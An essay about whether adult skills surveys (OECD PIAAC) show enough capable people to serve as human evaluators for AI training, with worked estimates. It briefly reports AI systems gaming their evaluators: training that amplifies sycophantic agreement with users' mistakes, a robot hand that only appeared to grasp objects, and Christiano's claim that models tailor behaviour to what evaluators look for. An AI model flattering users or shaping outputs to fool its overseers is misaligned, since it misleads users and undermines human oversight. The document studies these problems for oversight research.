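# Adult skills surveys and the supply of human evaluators for AI

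## Why the number of capable evaluators matters

Human evaluators judge the outputs of AI systems so that developers can train, test or check those systems. They are also called raters, annotators or labellers, and their judgements are known as human feedback. The work ranges from picking the friendlier of two chatbot replies to looking for the flaw in a page of computer code.

Developers need human feedback because a language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which makes it fluent but not helpful. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows a large model at that stage, Llama 3.1 405B Base, continuing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, online gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which was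 trained further using human feedback among other methods, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

Almost anyone who reads English could say which of those replies is better, but far fewer people could say which of two contract clauses leaves a tenant liable, or which of two proofs has a gap. The number who could do so depends partly on adult skills, which international surveys measure for reasons unrelated to AI. No published study seems to have applied those measurements to the recruitment of evaluators.

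### Three jobs, and what counts as a mistake

The most common job is comparison, in which the evaluator sees two outputs written for the same request and picks the better one. Developers like comparisons because recognising good work is usually easier than producing it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists this among the method's main attractions. In grading, the evaluator judges a single output against a standard, such as whether an answer is harmful or whether a summary matches the article. The remaining job is to check output that looks fine for hidden errors.

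Finding errors is hard. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in summaries written by a model. Missed errors also affect the other two jobs, since an evaluator who compares two summaries and overlooks the error in one will often pick the wrong summary.

Calling a pick "wrong" requires a ground truth, meaning a correct answer that someone has established independently of the judgement being tested. It can come from a proof, from running the code, or from waiting to see what happens. Chance performance is the score that guessing would earn. In a comparison where exactly one of two answers is correct, it is 50%. In grading, it depends on the share of outputs that are correct. If nine in ten are correct, an evaluator who approves everything without reading it scores 90%. An accuracy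 figure therefore means little without the chance score for the same items.

### From one click to a trained model

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a shop raised a price by 20% and then cut it by 20%, and asks it to confirm that the price is back where it started. In answer A the chatbot warmly agrees, and in answer B it explains that the price is now 4% lower. B is correct, but an evaluator who shares the user's misconception chooses A, and the developer's database records A as the better answer.

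Other evaluators judge the same sort of pair, and in this invented case 70% of them choose the agreeable answer. The developer then trains a reward model, a separate model whose task is to predict evaluators' judgements. It gives every answer a score, r, and its training adjusts the scores until the gap between two answers matches how often one beats the other. The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, is

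P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

For a 70% win rate the gap comes out at the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3, about 0.85, in favour of the wrong answer.

The next step is reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes many new answers, the reward model scores them in place of human evaluators, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version in which an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β measures how strongly training favours high-scoring answers. Suppose the chatbot originally gave the wrong answer about the price 20% of the time, and treat "agree" and "correct" as its only two options. The calculation doesn't use the true price. With β at 1, the wrong answer's share rises to 37%, and with β at 3 it reaches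 76%.

Random mistakes would have done less harm. If the evaluators had clicked without reading, the votes would have split evenly, the gap would have been zero, and the training would have favored neither answer. If most evaluators understood percentages and a few were tired, the gap would have been smaller but would still have favored the correct answer. The harm comes from shared errors, which many evaluators make on the same output for the same reason. Hiring a thousand more people with the same misconception would only help the reward model learn the 70% more precisely.

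Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this chain, with two qualifications. A mild preference for agreement on most pairs is not always enough, because a strong preference for the correction on a few pairs can outweigh it. Also, a model that already gives the right answer nearly every time changes little under moderate pressure.

They also tested reward models that others had built. They took factual questions, added a hint that the user held a mistaken belief, and generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Generating more answers made the one they kept more likely to endorse the mistake on questions where the reward model scored agreement higher,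 and more likely to correct it on the rest.

So the reward favoured the truth on most of these questions. The experiment also began with finished reward models, so it cannot trace the lean back to particular evaluators. To make that link, Shapira and colleagues rely on their theorems and on earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness. An evaluator might prefer such an answer out of tact or because they share the user's false belief, and only the second is a problem of skill.

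### Where an evaluator can be wrong

Some judgements have no correct answer. Choosing the more charming of two birthday poems is a matter of taste, and an evaluator with poor numeracy is as entitled to an opinion as anyone else. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for evaluators. They may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers don't have time to consider. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes or prefers. Or they may have the authority to decide how a system should behave, because they represent the people who will be affected by it.

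Whom a developer should recruit depends on the role evaluators play. Coyne argues that expertise matters when evaluators provide evidence about facts, and a developer may have good reason to exclude people who lack it. Evaluators need no special qualification to provide evidence about community opinion, and giving them authority requires a random or representative sample. A skills test would be harmful there because it would exclude part of the public whose views the developer is trying to learn.

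The meaning of disagreement also depends on the task. If evaluators disagree about whether a calculation is right, some of them have made a mistake, but disagreement about whether a joke is offensive may be exactly what the developer wanted to find out. On factual questions, agreement is more misleading than disagreement because evaluators can agree on a wrong answer, as the 70% in the price example did.

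In practice, evaluators often judge both fact and taste with a single click. An evaluator might know that the price fell by 4% and still choose the warmer answer. Coyne mainly recommends splitting the task into separate questions, such as which answer is correct and which has the better tone. The number of people capable of judging matters only for correctness. Almost everyone can judge tone, so the recruiting problem there is finding a representative group.

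### What happens as the outputs get harder

In the standard account of where human feedback fails, Casper and colleagues sort the problems into two groups. Tractable problems can be solved with better practice. For example, evaluators paid by the item cut corners, and some have a chatbot do the work, but a developer can change how it pays them and check more of what they submit. Fundamental problems would remain however well the developer ran the process, and solving them would require another method. Two of the fundamental problems concern evaluators directly. People judge difficult tasks poorly even with full information and plenty of time, and models can mislead them.

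A reward model learns what people approve of, which may not be what is good. In an experiment that Casper and colleagues describe, researchers trained a robot hand to grasp an object using feedback from people who watched flat images of it. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, where it looked as if it were grasping. Casper and colleagues class this problem as tractable because better camera angles would have helped, but a better view would not help an evaluator who cannot follow the argument they are judging.

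Their claim is about "humans" in general, though, which limits its use for recruitment. One group of people missed half the errors in the summaries, but others might have caught most of them, and a developer can choose whom to hire.

There is a serious case that the number of capable evaluators matters less than it did in 2023. According to Lambert, training on human preferences is now one part of a longer process and largely shapes style. A newer technique, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, handles much of the training in domains where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics problems with known solutions. If programs check correctness and people mostly judge style, ordinary readers can serve as evaluators.

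That argument holds for work the checkers can test. It leaves out work that needs understanding and has no automatic test, such as a legal opinion, a research plan, or a summary of conflicting medical evidence. Developers can have other AI systems judge some of that work, but then someone has to check whether those systems judge correctly, which raises the same problem again. Accounts of the training methods do not settle how large this remaining body of work is or whether it is growing.

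Researchers call the wider problem scalable oversight, a term that also covers methods meant to keep supervision accurate when work is too plentiful or too hard for unaided people to check. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares earlier work on each difficulty. Amodei and colleagues (2016) asked how to make effective use of limited human oversight, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) were concerned with supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. A developer can hire more people if there is too much work to check, but if the work is too hard, it needs abler people, and there may not be enough of them. The same paper found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods in production.

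### How good is good enough

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019), published before ChatGPT, asked whether people are good enough as judges and listed reasons to doubt it. People have biases and lack specialist knowledge. For example, deciding whether an injury amounts to malpractice may take knowledge of both medicine and law. Some questions also require more reasoning than a person can do in the time available.

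Irving and Askell suspected that the effect of debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person picks the winner, would depend on the judge's ability. Judges above some threshold would reward honest arguments and so reach better answers than they could alone, while judges below it would reward persuasive falsehoods and train the systems to produce more of them. They called this only an intuition and noted that it could fail if the threshold varied so much between questions that even strong judges fell short on many of them.

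Their own trials were informal. In one, two people debated a question in theoretical computer science in front of laypeople, and even the layperson who had been present throughout sided with the liar because they had misunderstood the question. One anecdote cannot establish a threshold, but it shows a judge failing at comprehension, which skills tests try to measure, before they could weigh the arguments.

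Irving and Askell also expected progress to be slow, because developers most want human judgement on questions with no other source of truth, where nobody can tell whether the judges are right. They proposed starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know but the judges do not.

The worry had become more urgent by November 2026, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that both think this training rewards a system for a high score rather than for real help, and that relying on human evaluators to control a superintelligent system is a glaring weakness. Hinton compared the task to "asking a five-year-old child to supervise an extremely tough adult". In a lecture covered by *Expert warns AI could create confusion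 to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano said that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for. Experiments on whether models mislead the people who judge them are directly relevant to that claim.

If Hinton's comparison came to hold for every kind of output, no one could evaluate outputs unaided, and no survey of adult skills could help. The number of capable evaluators matters before that point, when some people can still evaluate outputs that most people can't. Christiano seems to think work at this stage will be worthwhile for a while. According to the introduction to *Paul Christiano*, an interview by Patel (2026), he expects better graders (which need not be people) to help for the next few generations of models, though he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

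The missing figure is the number of adults who can evaluate difficult AI outputs. Public discussion of adult skills tends to focus on the bottom of the range. Axios' *AI is masking America's "post-literate" workforce*, for example, gives an estimate of roughly 130 million US adults who read below a sixth-grade level. That estimate indicates how many people would struggle with simple outputs, but it can't be used to work out how many could handle hard ones, because the number of people can fall very quickly toward the top of the skill range.

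The number of people who can evaluate AI outputs falls quickly as the required skill rises. As a rough illustration, suppose the relevant skill follows a bell curve in a country of 100 million adults, and everyone above a certain threshold can reliably judge a given class of outputs. If the threshold is the average, 50 million people qualify. About 16 million qualify if it is one standard deviation above average, 2.3 million if it is two, and roughly 135,000 if it is three. The first of these equal steps removes about two-thirds of the pool, and the last removes more than nine-tenths. Real skills may not follow a bell curve, and these thresholds are not estimates for any actual task. Replacing the assumed curve with a measured one requires test results from a representative sample of adults, which the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills collects.

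## What the adult skills surveys measure

The Survey of Adult Skills is a test of reading, everyday mathematics and problem solving that interviewers give in people's homes. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, runs it under the programme name PIAAC. About 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 took part in the latest round, between September 2022 and August 2023, in 31 countries and economies. "Economies" covers places such as England and the Flemish Region of Belgium, which took part without the rest of their countries. The survey followed the International Adult Literacy Survey of the 1990s and the Adult Literacy and Life Skills Survey of the 2000s. Its first round ran through most of the 2010s.

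For this survey, each country drew a random sample from a population register or a list of homes, so the results can represent nearly everyone in the age range, including people who would never sign up for a test. Employers and websites also test adults, but mostly people who apply or volunteer.

### How the test works

An interviewer meets the person at home, or somewhere else they agree on, and first asks about age, schooling and work. The person then takes the test alone on a tablet while the interviewer stays nearby. According to the OECD's *The methodology of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills*, the test has no time limit, and anyone may use a calculator, a notepad and a pen. The interviewer may fix a technical problem but may not help with an answer. The scores therefore show what people can do without a time limit, while an evaluator paid by the item works under more pressure.

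Everyone starts with the same sixteen fairly easy questions, eight in reading and eight in numeracy. People who fail them get only very basic exercises. For most of the others, software uses their early answers and background to choose later reading and numeracy questions of suitable difficulty. Each person is tested in only two of the three domains.

Each person answers only some of the questions, so statisticians combine those answers with the person's self-reported background to produce a set of plausible scores instead of a single score. These scores work well for estimating how skill is spread across a large group. They don't certify individuals, and a developer could not use them to pick evaluators even if the names were public.

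The OECD's *Measuring cognitive skills in the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* defines the survey's three domains broadly. Literacy covers finding, understanding and evaluating written text, including websites and pages that contradict each other. Numeracy covers using mathematical information and reasoning critically about it in adult life. Adaptive problem solving, new in this round, covers reaching a goal in a changing situation where the method isn't obvious at the start.

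Evaluating a text is the part of literacy closest to an evaluator's work, but it has the fewest questions on the test. Of the 80 literacy questions, 30 test finding something in a text, 35 test understanding the text, and 15 test evaluating it, for instance by deciding what would make an online review more credible.

### One scale for people and questions

People and questions share a scale from 0 to 500. The OECD's *Reporting the results of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* defines a question's difficulty as the score at which a person has a 67% chance of answering it correctly. Someone who scores 300 should get about two in three questions of difficulty 300 right. The Bradley-Terry formula for reward models is similar, but it uses the gap between two answers rather than the gap between a person and a question.

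The figure of 67% is a convention. If the OECD had chosen 50%, every question would have a lower difficulty number, though the questions and the people would be the same. For a person who scores 300 in literacy, the OECD gives these chances of success:

| Difficulty of the question | 200 | 250 | 300 | 350 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct answer | 97% | 95% | 67% | 28% |

A person is less than half as likely to answer a question correctly when it is 50 points above their level as when it is at their level. An evaluator who does well on one set of outputs may therefore do badly on a slightly harder set.

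The 95% figure looks too high, though. The OECD also publishes a fuller table that groups the questions into bands of difficulty. In that table, a person who scores 300 has an 83% chance of correctly answering literacy questions between 226 and 275, a band centred on 250. The lower figure is safer for predicting an evaluator's accuracy, because it implies an error rate of 17% on easier material, more than three times the 5% implied by the higher figure.

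The same bands, each 50 points wide except at the two ends, serve as proficiency levels for people. A person can be placed at Level 4 without being able to do Level 4 tasks reliably. The OECD's rule of thumb is that someone at the bottom of a level will get about half of that level's questions right. In the fuller table for literacy, a person who scores 325, at the edge of Level 4, has a 43% chance of getting a Level 4 question right. The chance is 61% at 350 and 77% at 375. Getting nine in ten of them right takes a score somewhere above 400, well inside Level 5, and the equivalent in numeracy takes more than 425.

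### How many people reach each level

The table below shows the average share of adults at each level across participating OECD countries and economies. The figures come from the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*. Countries vary widely around these averages.

| Level | Score | Literacy | Numeracy | Adaptive problem solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below Level 1 | under 176 | 8.9% | 8.6% | 7.7% |
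| Level 1 | 176–225 | 17.1% | 16.3% | 21.5% |
| Level 2 | 226–275 | 31.4% | 30.6% | 38.5% |
| Level 3 | 276–325 | 30.9% | 30.6% | 27.3% |
| Level 4 | 326–375 | 10.6% | 12.2% | 5.0% (326 and above) |
| Level 5 | 376 and above | 1.1% | 1.7% | no such level |

Most adults score at the middle levels. At Level 2 in literacy, people can navigate a simple website with several pages and draw an inference from neighbouring sentences. At Level 3, they can compare information from dense texts and deal with conflicting sources. At Level 4, they can handle long texts in which the distracting material is as prominent as the material they need, and can weigh subtle claims about evidence. In numeracy, the 1.7% of adults who score at Level 5 can judge whether a set of data supports or refutes a claim, a skill a developer might well want in anyone who checks a model's research summaries.

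The average score is 260 in literacy, 263 in numeracy and 251 in adaptive problem solving, with standard deviations of 55, 58 and 47 points. In a rough comparison that the OECD does not make, a bell curve with the same average and spread matches the share of people at 326 or above almost exactly in literacy and numeracy, but overestimates the share at Level 5. It would put about 1.7% of adults at that level in literacy and 2.6% in numeracy, where the survey found 1.1% and 1.7%. There may therefore be fewer very strong readers than a bell curve suggests, although some of the gap may arise because the test has few questions hard enough to tell very strong people apart.

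### What the hardest questions ask

The question named "Desk Cycling" has a difficulty of 362, near the top of Level 4 in literacy. By the 67% convention, a person needs a score of 362 to get questions like this right two times in three. People read an article about small pedalling devices that fit under a desk, then a blog where four users describe using one. They have to choose a statement that both a particular blogger and the director of a study quoted in the article would agree with. Some of the wrong options fit only one of the two people, and others fit a different blogger. The question is hard because people have to keep track of who believes what. It requires no special vocabulary and no more than a few minutes of reading.

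"Electric Cars", at 348 in numeracy, gives the prices of a diesel car and an electric one, the cost of driving each for a kilometre, and the distance the owner drives in a year. People have to work out how long the electric car takes to make up for its higher price. To use invented numbers, if the electric car costs €5,400 more and saves 8 cents a kilometre, an owner who drives 15,000 kilometres a year saves €1,200 a year and breaks even after four and a half years. The arithmetic is easy with a calculator, but people have to decide for themselves which numbers to combine and in what order.

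"Ships Ahoy" is a problem-solving task with a difficulty of 350. People steer a simulated boat past islands and through changing winds to a harbour, and they see the route only as the boat moves along it.

The hardest question in the survey, "Flying Hours", has a difficulty of 496. It shows the average flying hours and monthly salaries of pilots at ten airlines and asks which of four types of graph best displays the relationship between the two. The answer is presumably a scatter plot, which a statistician would choose at once, but hardly any adults score high enough to be likely to get it right. The scale measures how hard a question is for adults in general, which can differ greatly from how hard it is for someone with the right training.

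The OECD's *Characteristics of all items used in the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* lists no literacy questions at Level 5 and eight at Level 4, the hardest at 372 points. The OECD says that limited testing time mostly ruled out the very long documents and complicated searches that harder questions would need. The statistical model therefore places 1.1% of adults at Level 5 based on how well they answered easier questions. The OECD acknowledges that its description of what these adults can do is a guess based on the hardest Level 4 tasks.

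Of the eight Level 4 literacy questions on the list, which separate strong readers from average ones, seven test understanding and only one tests evaluation. Evaluation has a larger share in numeracy, with six of the sixteen questions at Levels 4 and 5. A high literacy score is therefore good evidence that a person can follow a hard text, but weaker evidence that they would notice when the text is wrong, which is what a developer needs from them.

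The designers also left out specialised texts from particular jobs, because people would need background knowledge to understand them. A person at Level 5, the highest level, may therefore know no law, medicine or programming. The OECD reasonably objects to calling the tested skills "basic", since comparing two conflicting sources can be demanding in any field. But the survey cannot identify who could find a mistake in a contract or a proof.

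### How hard people tried

The result has no consequences for the person who takes the test. People in the United States received $100 for completing it, according to the *PIAAC Cycle 2 Methodology and Technical Notes* from the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), the government office responsible for the survey there. The payment gave people a reason to finish the test but little reason to think hard about it.

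Poland is an example of how much this can matter. Its average literacy score fell by 30.9 points between the two rounds, more than half a proficiency level, although its adults had become more educated. *Did Illiteracy Double in Poland?* (Sitek and Chyl-Tanaś, 2026), presented at a conference that August, examined how people behaved during the test. It found that the share of very rapid literacy answers rose from 0.4% to 6.2% and the share of questions left blank rose from 5.6% to 14.2%, while the share of wrong answers barely changed.

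Sitek and Chyl-Tanaś also compared interviewers who worked in the same localities. Differences between interviewers accounted for 15 to 18% of the variation in scores, when ideally they would account for none. The same calculation on respondents' observable characteristics gave 1 to 3%, so it is unlikely that some interviewers happened to visit abler people. Sitek and Chyl-Tanaś don't try to correct the Polish result, and they say they cannot fully separate careless interviewers from careless respondents.

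The OECD found suspicious patterns in the work of nine Polish interviewers and discarded the test answers from 559 interviews by six of them. It still advises caution about Poland's results, because many other respondents there seem to have made little effort. Unusual response patterns also clustered around a few interviewers in Israel, Lithuania, New Zealand, the Slovak Republic and Spain.

Low effort distorts the bottom of the distribution more than the top. A capable person who taps through the questions can end up at Level 1, but hardly anyone reaches Level 4 without trying. Low effort therefore probably makes the number of people who score high somewhat smaller than the number who could.

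### Who answered

The effect of non-response is harder to judge than the effect of careless answers. If people who refuse or can't be reached differ in skill from those who take part, the results will be skewed, which is known as non-response bias. The OECD set a goal of a 70% response rate, and only Korea (73%) and the Slovak Republic (70%) met it. Denmark had the lowest rate at 27%, and the United States reached 28%.

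Statisticians reduce it by giving more weight to participants who resemble the missing people in education, age and other characteristics. When the OECD tried other reasonable ways of weighting, no country's average score moved by more than four points. A shift that small is negligible for an average but would matter more at the top of the scale. If everyone's literacy score shifted by four points, a bell-curve calculation suggests that the share at Level 4 or above, now 11.7%, would change by almost one and a half percentage points, or about an eighth of that group.

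American interviewers recorded how many attempts it took to reach each person, which allows an indirect check for nonresponse bias. People who responded at the first attempt scored 12 to 14 points below the final average. The average for everyone who responded within four attempts was within a point of the final one. Little bias remains if the people who never responded resemble those who took longest to reach, but this is an assumption, because no one has tested the people who refused.

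NCES also estimated how much the survey reveals about the skills of the whole sample, including the people who didn't take part:

information = RR + (1 − RR) × R².

RR is the response rate, and R² is the share of the variation in scores that the weighting variables explain. The result for the United States was 56 to 59%, which implies an R² of about 0.4. Weighting by education and other characteristics makes up for part of the nonresponse, so the American data are about as trustworthy as an unadjusted survey with twice the response rate. The OECD rates the United States as medium caution and only Italy and Latvia as "high caution". The higher rating means that bias is more likely, not necessarily larger.

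The test language causes a different kind of error. Each country chooses which languages to offer, and the United States offers only English. The OECD gives the example of a British person in France who might read poorly in French but very well in English. For people who could not complete the opening interview, the OECD estimated scores from a short questionnaire in their own language, and the shares above include those estimates. Some adults with low scores could therefore be excellent evaluators of outputs in their first language.

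### Why a level is not a school grade

In the United States, the survey is best known for the claim that 54% of adults read below a sixth-grade level, the standard for a child of eleven or twelve. The survey's designers never made this claim. Snopes' *Do More Than Half of Americans Read Below 6th-Grade Level?* (2022) rated it true and traced it to a 2020 analysis by the polling company Gallup, which used American data from the survey's first round. Schmidt (2022) also credited Gallup and put the number of these adults at about 130 million, the figure Axios repeated.

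The claim spread again in November 2024 through a social media post with nearly four million views. This time the fact-checkers disagreed with it. In *Recent claims about American literacy statistics are misleading*, the St. Louis television station KSDK reported that APM Research Lab, a research group that had published the grade-level version, had since retracted it. A prominent columnist repeated the claim after the retraction, and Haspel and Greco (2026) responded in *Are most Americans illiterate?* that the test was not designed to show what a pupil in a given grade should be able to do.

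The 54% appears to be the share of American adults who scored below Level 3. By the same reasoning, 57% of adults across the OECD countries would read worse than a twelve-year-old, since 57% scored below Level 3 in the table above. But some people at Level 2 can find out how to order a recycling cart from a six-page website whose page names give little help. People can also answer some questions above their level. Someone with a literacy score of 275, at the very top of Level 2, has a 54% chance of answering a Level 3 question correctly.

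School grade levels are also the wrong unit for measuring adults' skills. NCES's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the agency refused to set grade equivalents for an earlier American survey of adult literacy because adults often have uneven skills. A nurse may read dosage tables fluently but struggle with a newspaper editorial, so no single grade level describes both skills.

The Axios figure is therefore a poor guide even to how many people would struggle with simple AI outputs. A better starting point is the share of adults who score at Level 1 or below in literacy, which averages 26% across OECD countries. Adults at Level 1 can find a clearly marked fact on a single page, but they have less than a 50% chance of correctly answering most questions that require them to connect or compare what they read.

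## Estimating how many people clear a given bar

The survey puts people and questions on the same scale, so a developer who can say how hard an evaluator's task is can estimate how many adults could do it. The estimate takes four steps:

1. Describe what the evaluator has to read, work out and decide.
2. Find published survey questions that make similar demands, and use their difficulty for the task.
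3. Set an accuracy bar, the share of judgements an evaluator must get right to count as reliable for that kind of output.
4. Work out what score a person needs to reach the bar, and find the share of adults who score at least that high.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many people meet a given skill threshold for evaluating AI. The figures below are illustrative calculations from the OECD's data, and changing some of the assumptions could change the results severalfold.

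### A worked example

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how soon a heat pump would pay for itself. The pump costs €6,000 more than a gas boiler. Heat costs 11 cents a unit from the boiler and 6 cents from the pump, and the house uses 12,000 units a year. The chatbot answers "about four and a half years". This answer counts the whole gas bill of €1,320 a year as a saving and leaves out the €720 a year it costs to run the pump. The real saving is €600 a year, so the pump takes ten years to pay for itself. An evaluator has to decide whether the chatbot's answer is correct.

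To do that, the evaluator has to pick the relevant numbers out of a short text, decide which operations to do and in what order, and compare the result with the chatbot's. The task requires no special vocabulary, and a calculator can do the arithmetic.

The heat pump task makes almost the same demands as "Electric Cars", the numeracy question about how long an electric car takes to make up for its higher price. That question has a difficulty of 348, so 350 is a fair round figure for the heat pump task.

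The match has to depend on what people must do, because questions on the same topic can differ widely in difficulty. The OECD's list includes another question about electric cars with a difficulty of only 301. Three questions about vaccines have difficulties of 269, 271 and 422.

The developer chooses how accurate evaluators must be. On a question of difficulty 350, a person needs a score of 350 to have a 67% chance of answering correctly, because that is how the survey defines difficulty. For a 95% chance, the OECD's short table of success rates suggests a score about 50 points above the question's difficulty, or about 400.

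The OECD publishes the share of adults at each proficiency level but not the share above 350 or 400, so this estimate assumes that scores follow a bell curve. In numeracy, the survey's average is 263 and its standard deviation is 58. On that curve, 6.7% of adults score above 350, which is 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and 0.9% score above 400, which is 2.4 standard deviations above it. For a reading task of the same difficulty, the literacy average of 260 and standard deviation of 55 give 5.1% above 350 and 0.55% above 400.

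Raising the bar from 67% to 95% therefore excludes about six in seven of the people who could judge the heat pump answer and about eight in nine of those who could do the reading task.

### Why the true share is probably lower

The bell curve overestimates the share of adults with the highest scores, as it did for Level 5. A steeper curve, fitted to the published shares at both 326 and 376, puts only 0.4% of adults above 400 in numeracy and 0.2% in literacy.

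A score of 400 is also probably too low for a 95% bar, because the success rates in the OECD's fuller tables are lower than those in its short table. The table below combines the OECD's success rates for Level 4 numeracy questions with the share of adults above each score on the two curves.

| Numeracy score | Level 4 questions answered correctly | Adults above this score (bell curve) | Adults above this score (steeper curve) |
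|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 66% | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| 375 | 76% | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 400 | 84% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 425 | 89% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

The OECD's table ends at a score of 425, where people still get one in nine Level 4 numeracy questions wrong. In literacy, people with that score succeed 94% of the time, and the bell curve implies that about one adult in 750 scores higher. The share of adults who clear a 95% bar is therefore well under 1% and may be closer to one in a thousand.

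The survey can't narrow this down much further because it has few questions this hard. No numeracy question has a difficulty between 364 and 422, and the hardest literacy question that requires people to evaluate a text is at 329, just inside Level 4.

Small mistakes in matching the task also matter more at the top. If the task needed a numeracy score of 390 instead of 400, the bell curve would put 1.4% of adults above it. If it needed 410, the share would be 0.6%. Nobody can place a task within ten points by reading descriptions of survey questions. Matching the heat pump task to the easier question about electric cars would be a worse mistake. At a 67% bar, it would raise the estimate from 7% of adults to 26%.

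Even so, the estimate rules out treating everyone at Level 4 or above as able to judge Level 4 outputs. About 12% of adults reach that level in literacy and 14% in numeracy, but someone who only just reaches it in numeracy gets 55% of Level 4 questions right. The group that would get at least 95% right is at most one-fifteenth the size of the group that reaches Level 4.

The right bar depends on what happens to evaluators' mistakes. If many evaluators compare outputs for training and their errors are random, a bar of 67% may be enough. It would be far too low for one person checking a medical summary that nobody else will read.

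The bar should also apply to outputs of similar difficulty. Someone with a numeracy score of 350 gets 99% of Level 2 questions right, 85% of Level 3 and 66% of Level 4. On a batch that is 50% Level 2, 30% Level 3 and 20% Level 4, this person would average 88% despite getting about a third of the Level 4 questions wrong.

### From a share to a number of people

The survey's participants represent 673 million people, according to the OECD. Of these, 0.9% is about six million, but that is not necessarily the number of people who could check the heat pump answer reliably.

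The OECD average counts every country equally, whatever its population, so it can't be used to estimate how many people clear a given bar. In Finland, 35% of adults reach Level 4 or above in literacy, and in Chile 2% do. The average of the two percentages is 18.5%. But Chile has about three and a half times as many people as Finland, so only about 9% of the two countries' adults combined reach Level 4 or above. The average also leaves out Croatia and Singapore, which took part in the survey but don't belong to the OECD.

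Calculating a proper total would require multiplying each country's share by its adult population and adding the results. That total would still include people who clear the bar but don't want to evaluate chatbots, such as surgeons and judges.

### When a task needs two skills

Many outputs require both careful reading and numeracy to evaluate. If the two skills were unrelated, the share of adults at Level 4 or above in both would be 11.7% of 13.9%, or 1.6%.

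Scores in the three domains are closely related, though. In Japan, 10 to 11% of adults score at Level 1 or below in each domain. If the domains were unrelated, about 0.1% would score that low in all three, but the OECD found that 7% do. Across OECD countries, 18% of adults score that low in all three, according to *Do Adults Have the Skills They Need to Thrive*.

The overlap between skills may be smaller among high scorers than among low scorers. Someone who barely knows the test language, or who taps through the questions without reading them, will score low in everything, and nothing similar makes people score high in everything. The OECD's reported correlation of 0.88 between literacy and numeracy is between countries' average scores, so it doesn't apply to individuals.

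The calculation therefore needs an assumed correlation between the two skills. If both skills follow bell curves, 7.5% of adults reach Level 4 or above in both when the correlation among individuals is 0.8, and 5.4% do when it is 0.6. The difference from the naive calculation grows as the bar rises. About one adult in 400 would score above 400 in both skills if the correlation were 0.8, one in 850 if it were 0.6, and one in 20,000 if the skills were unrelated.

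Scores in different skill domains can't be compared directly. The OECD's *PIAAC. Proficiency in key information-processing skills among adults* explains that someone who scores 260 in numeracy and 240 in literacy is not necessarily better at numeracy. A developer who needs evaluators with both skills should match the task's reading and numeracy demands to survey questions separately, and may end up with a different minimum score for each.

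### Whether judging is as hard as answering

The worked example assumes that judging an answer is as hard as producing it, but judging could be easier. Anyone who suspects the answer is ten years can check by multiplying €600 by ten, which takes less ingenuity than working out the method.

But it could also be harder, because the evaluator has a fluent wrong answer in front of them, which someone taking the survey does not. The chatbot's arithmetic is correct, so an evaluator who follows it may agree with every line and never think of the missing running costs.

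There is little direct evidence on which effect is larger. *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), a small pilot study, asked people whether they could solve problems themselves and whether they could verify an AI system's answers. On simple problems, all of them said they could find the answer and 86% said they could verify one. On complex problems, the figures were 64% and 59%. The percentages fit a group of 22, in which case the gap on complex problems would be one person. These are also self-assessments, which are a weak guide to what people can do.

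*Mind2Web 2* (2025) provides evidence from actual judgements by comparing people's verdicts with those of an automated judge. Both checked claims in the long answers that AI systems write after searching the web. When they disagreed, an experienced developer of automated judges reviewed the case with the person. In 27 cases the person had made the mistake, once by relying on the wrong year. The researchers attributed these mistakes to the length and complexity of the answers. They re-examined only the disagreements, so they would have missed any error that the person and the automated judge both made.

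AI models can also misjudge answers to problems they have solved correctly. *S2J* (2025) measured how often this happened. To reduce these errors, it had the models write their own solution before choosing the better answer. The paper studied models rather than people, but an evaluator who works out the payback time before reading the chatbot's explanation would be harder to mislead.

Guessing complicates the comparison too, since a coin toss already picks the correct one of two outputs half the time. Suppose an evaluator knows the answer to a share k of the items and guesses on the rest. Their accuracy is then

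accuracy = k + (1 − k)/2.

An evaluator who knows the answer two times in three, and guesses between two options the rest of the time, will be right 83% of the time. One who is right 67% of the time knows the answer only a third of the time. A bar of 95% on comparisons therefore requires knowing 90% of the answers. For a literacy task of difficulty 350, this lowers the required score from about 425 to a little over 400. The bell curve then puts roughly three times as many adults above the required score, only because the comparison format makes the same 95% bar less strict.

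The formula also assumes that people who don't know the answer choose at random. When many of them share a misconception, as in the earlier price example, they do worse than chance.

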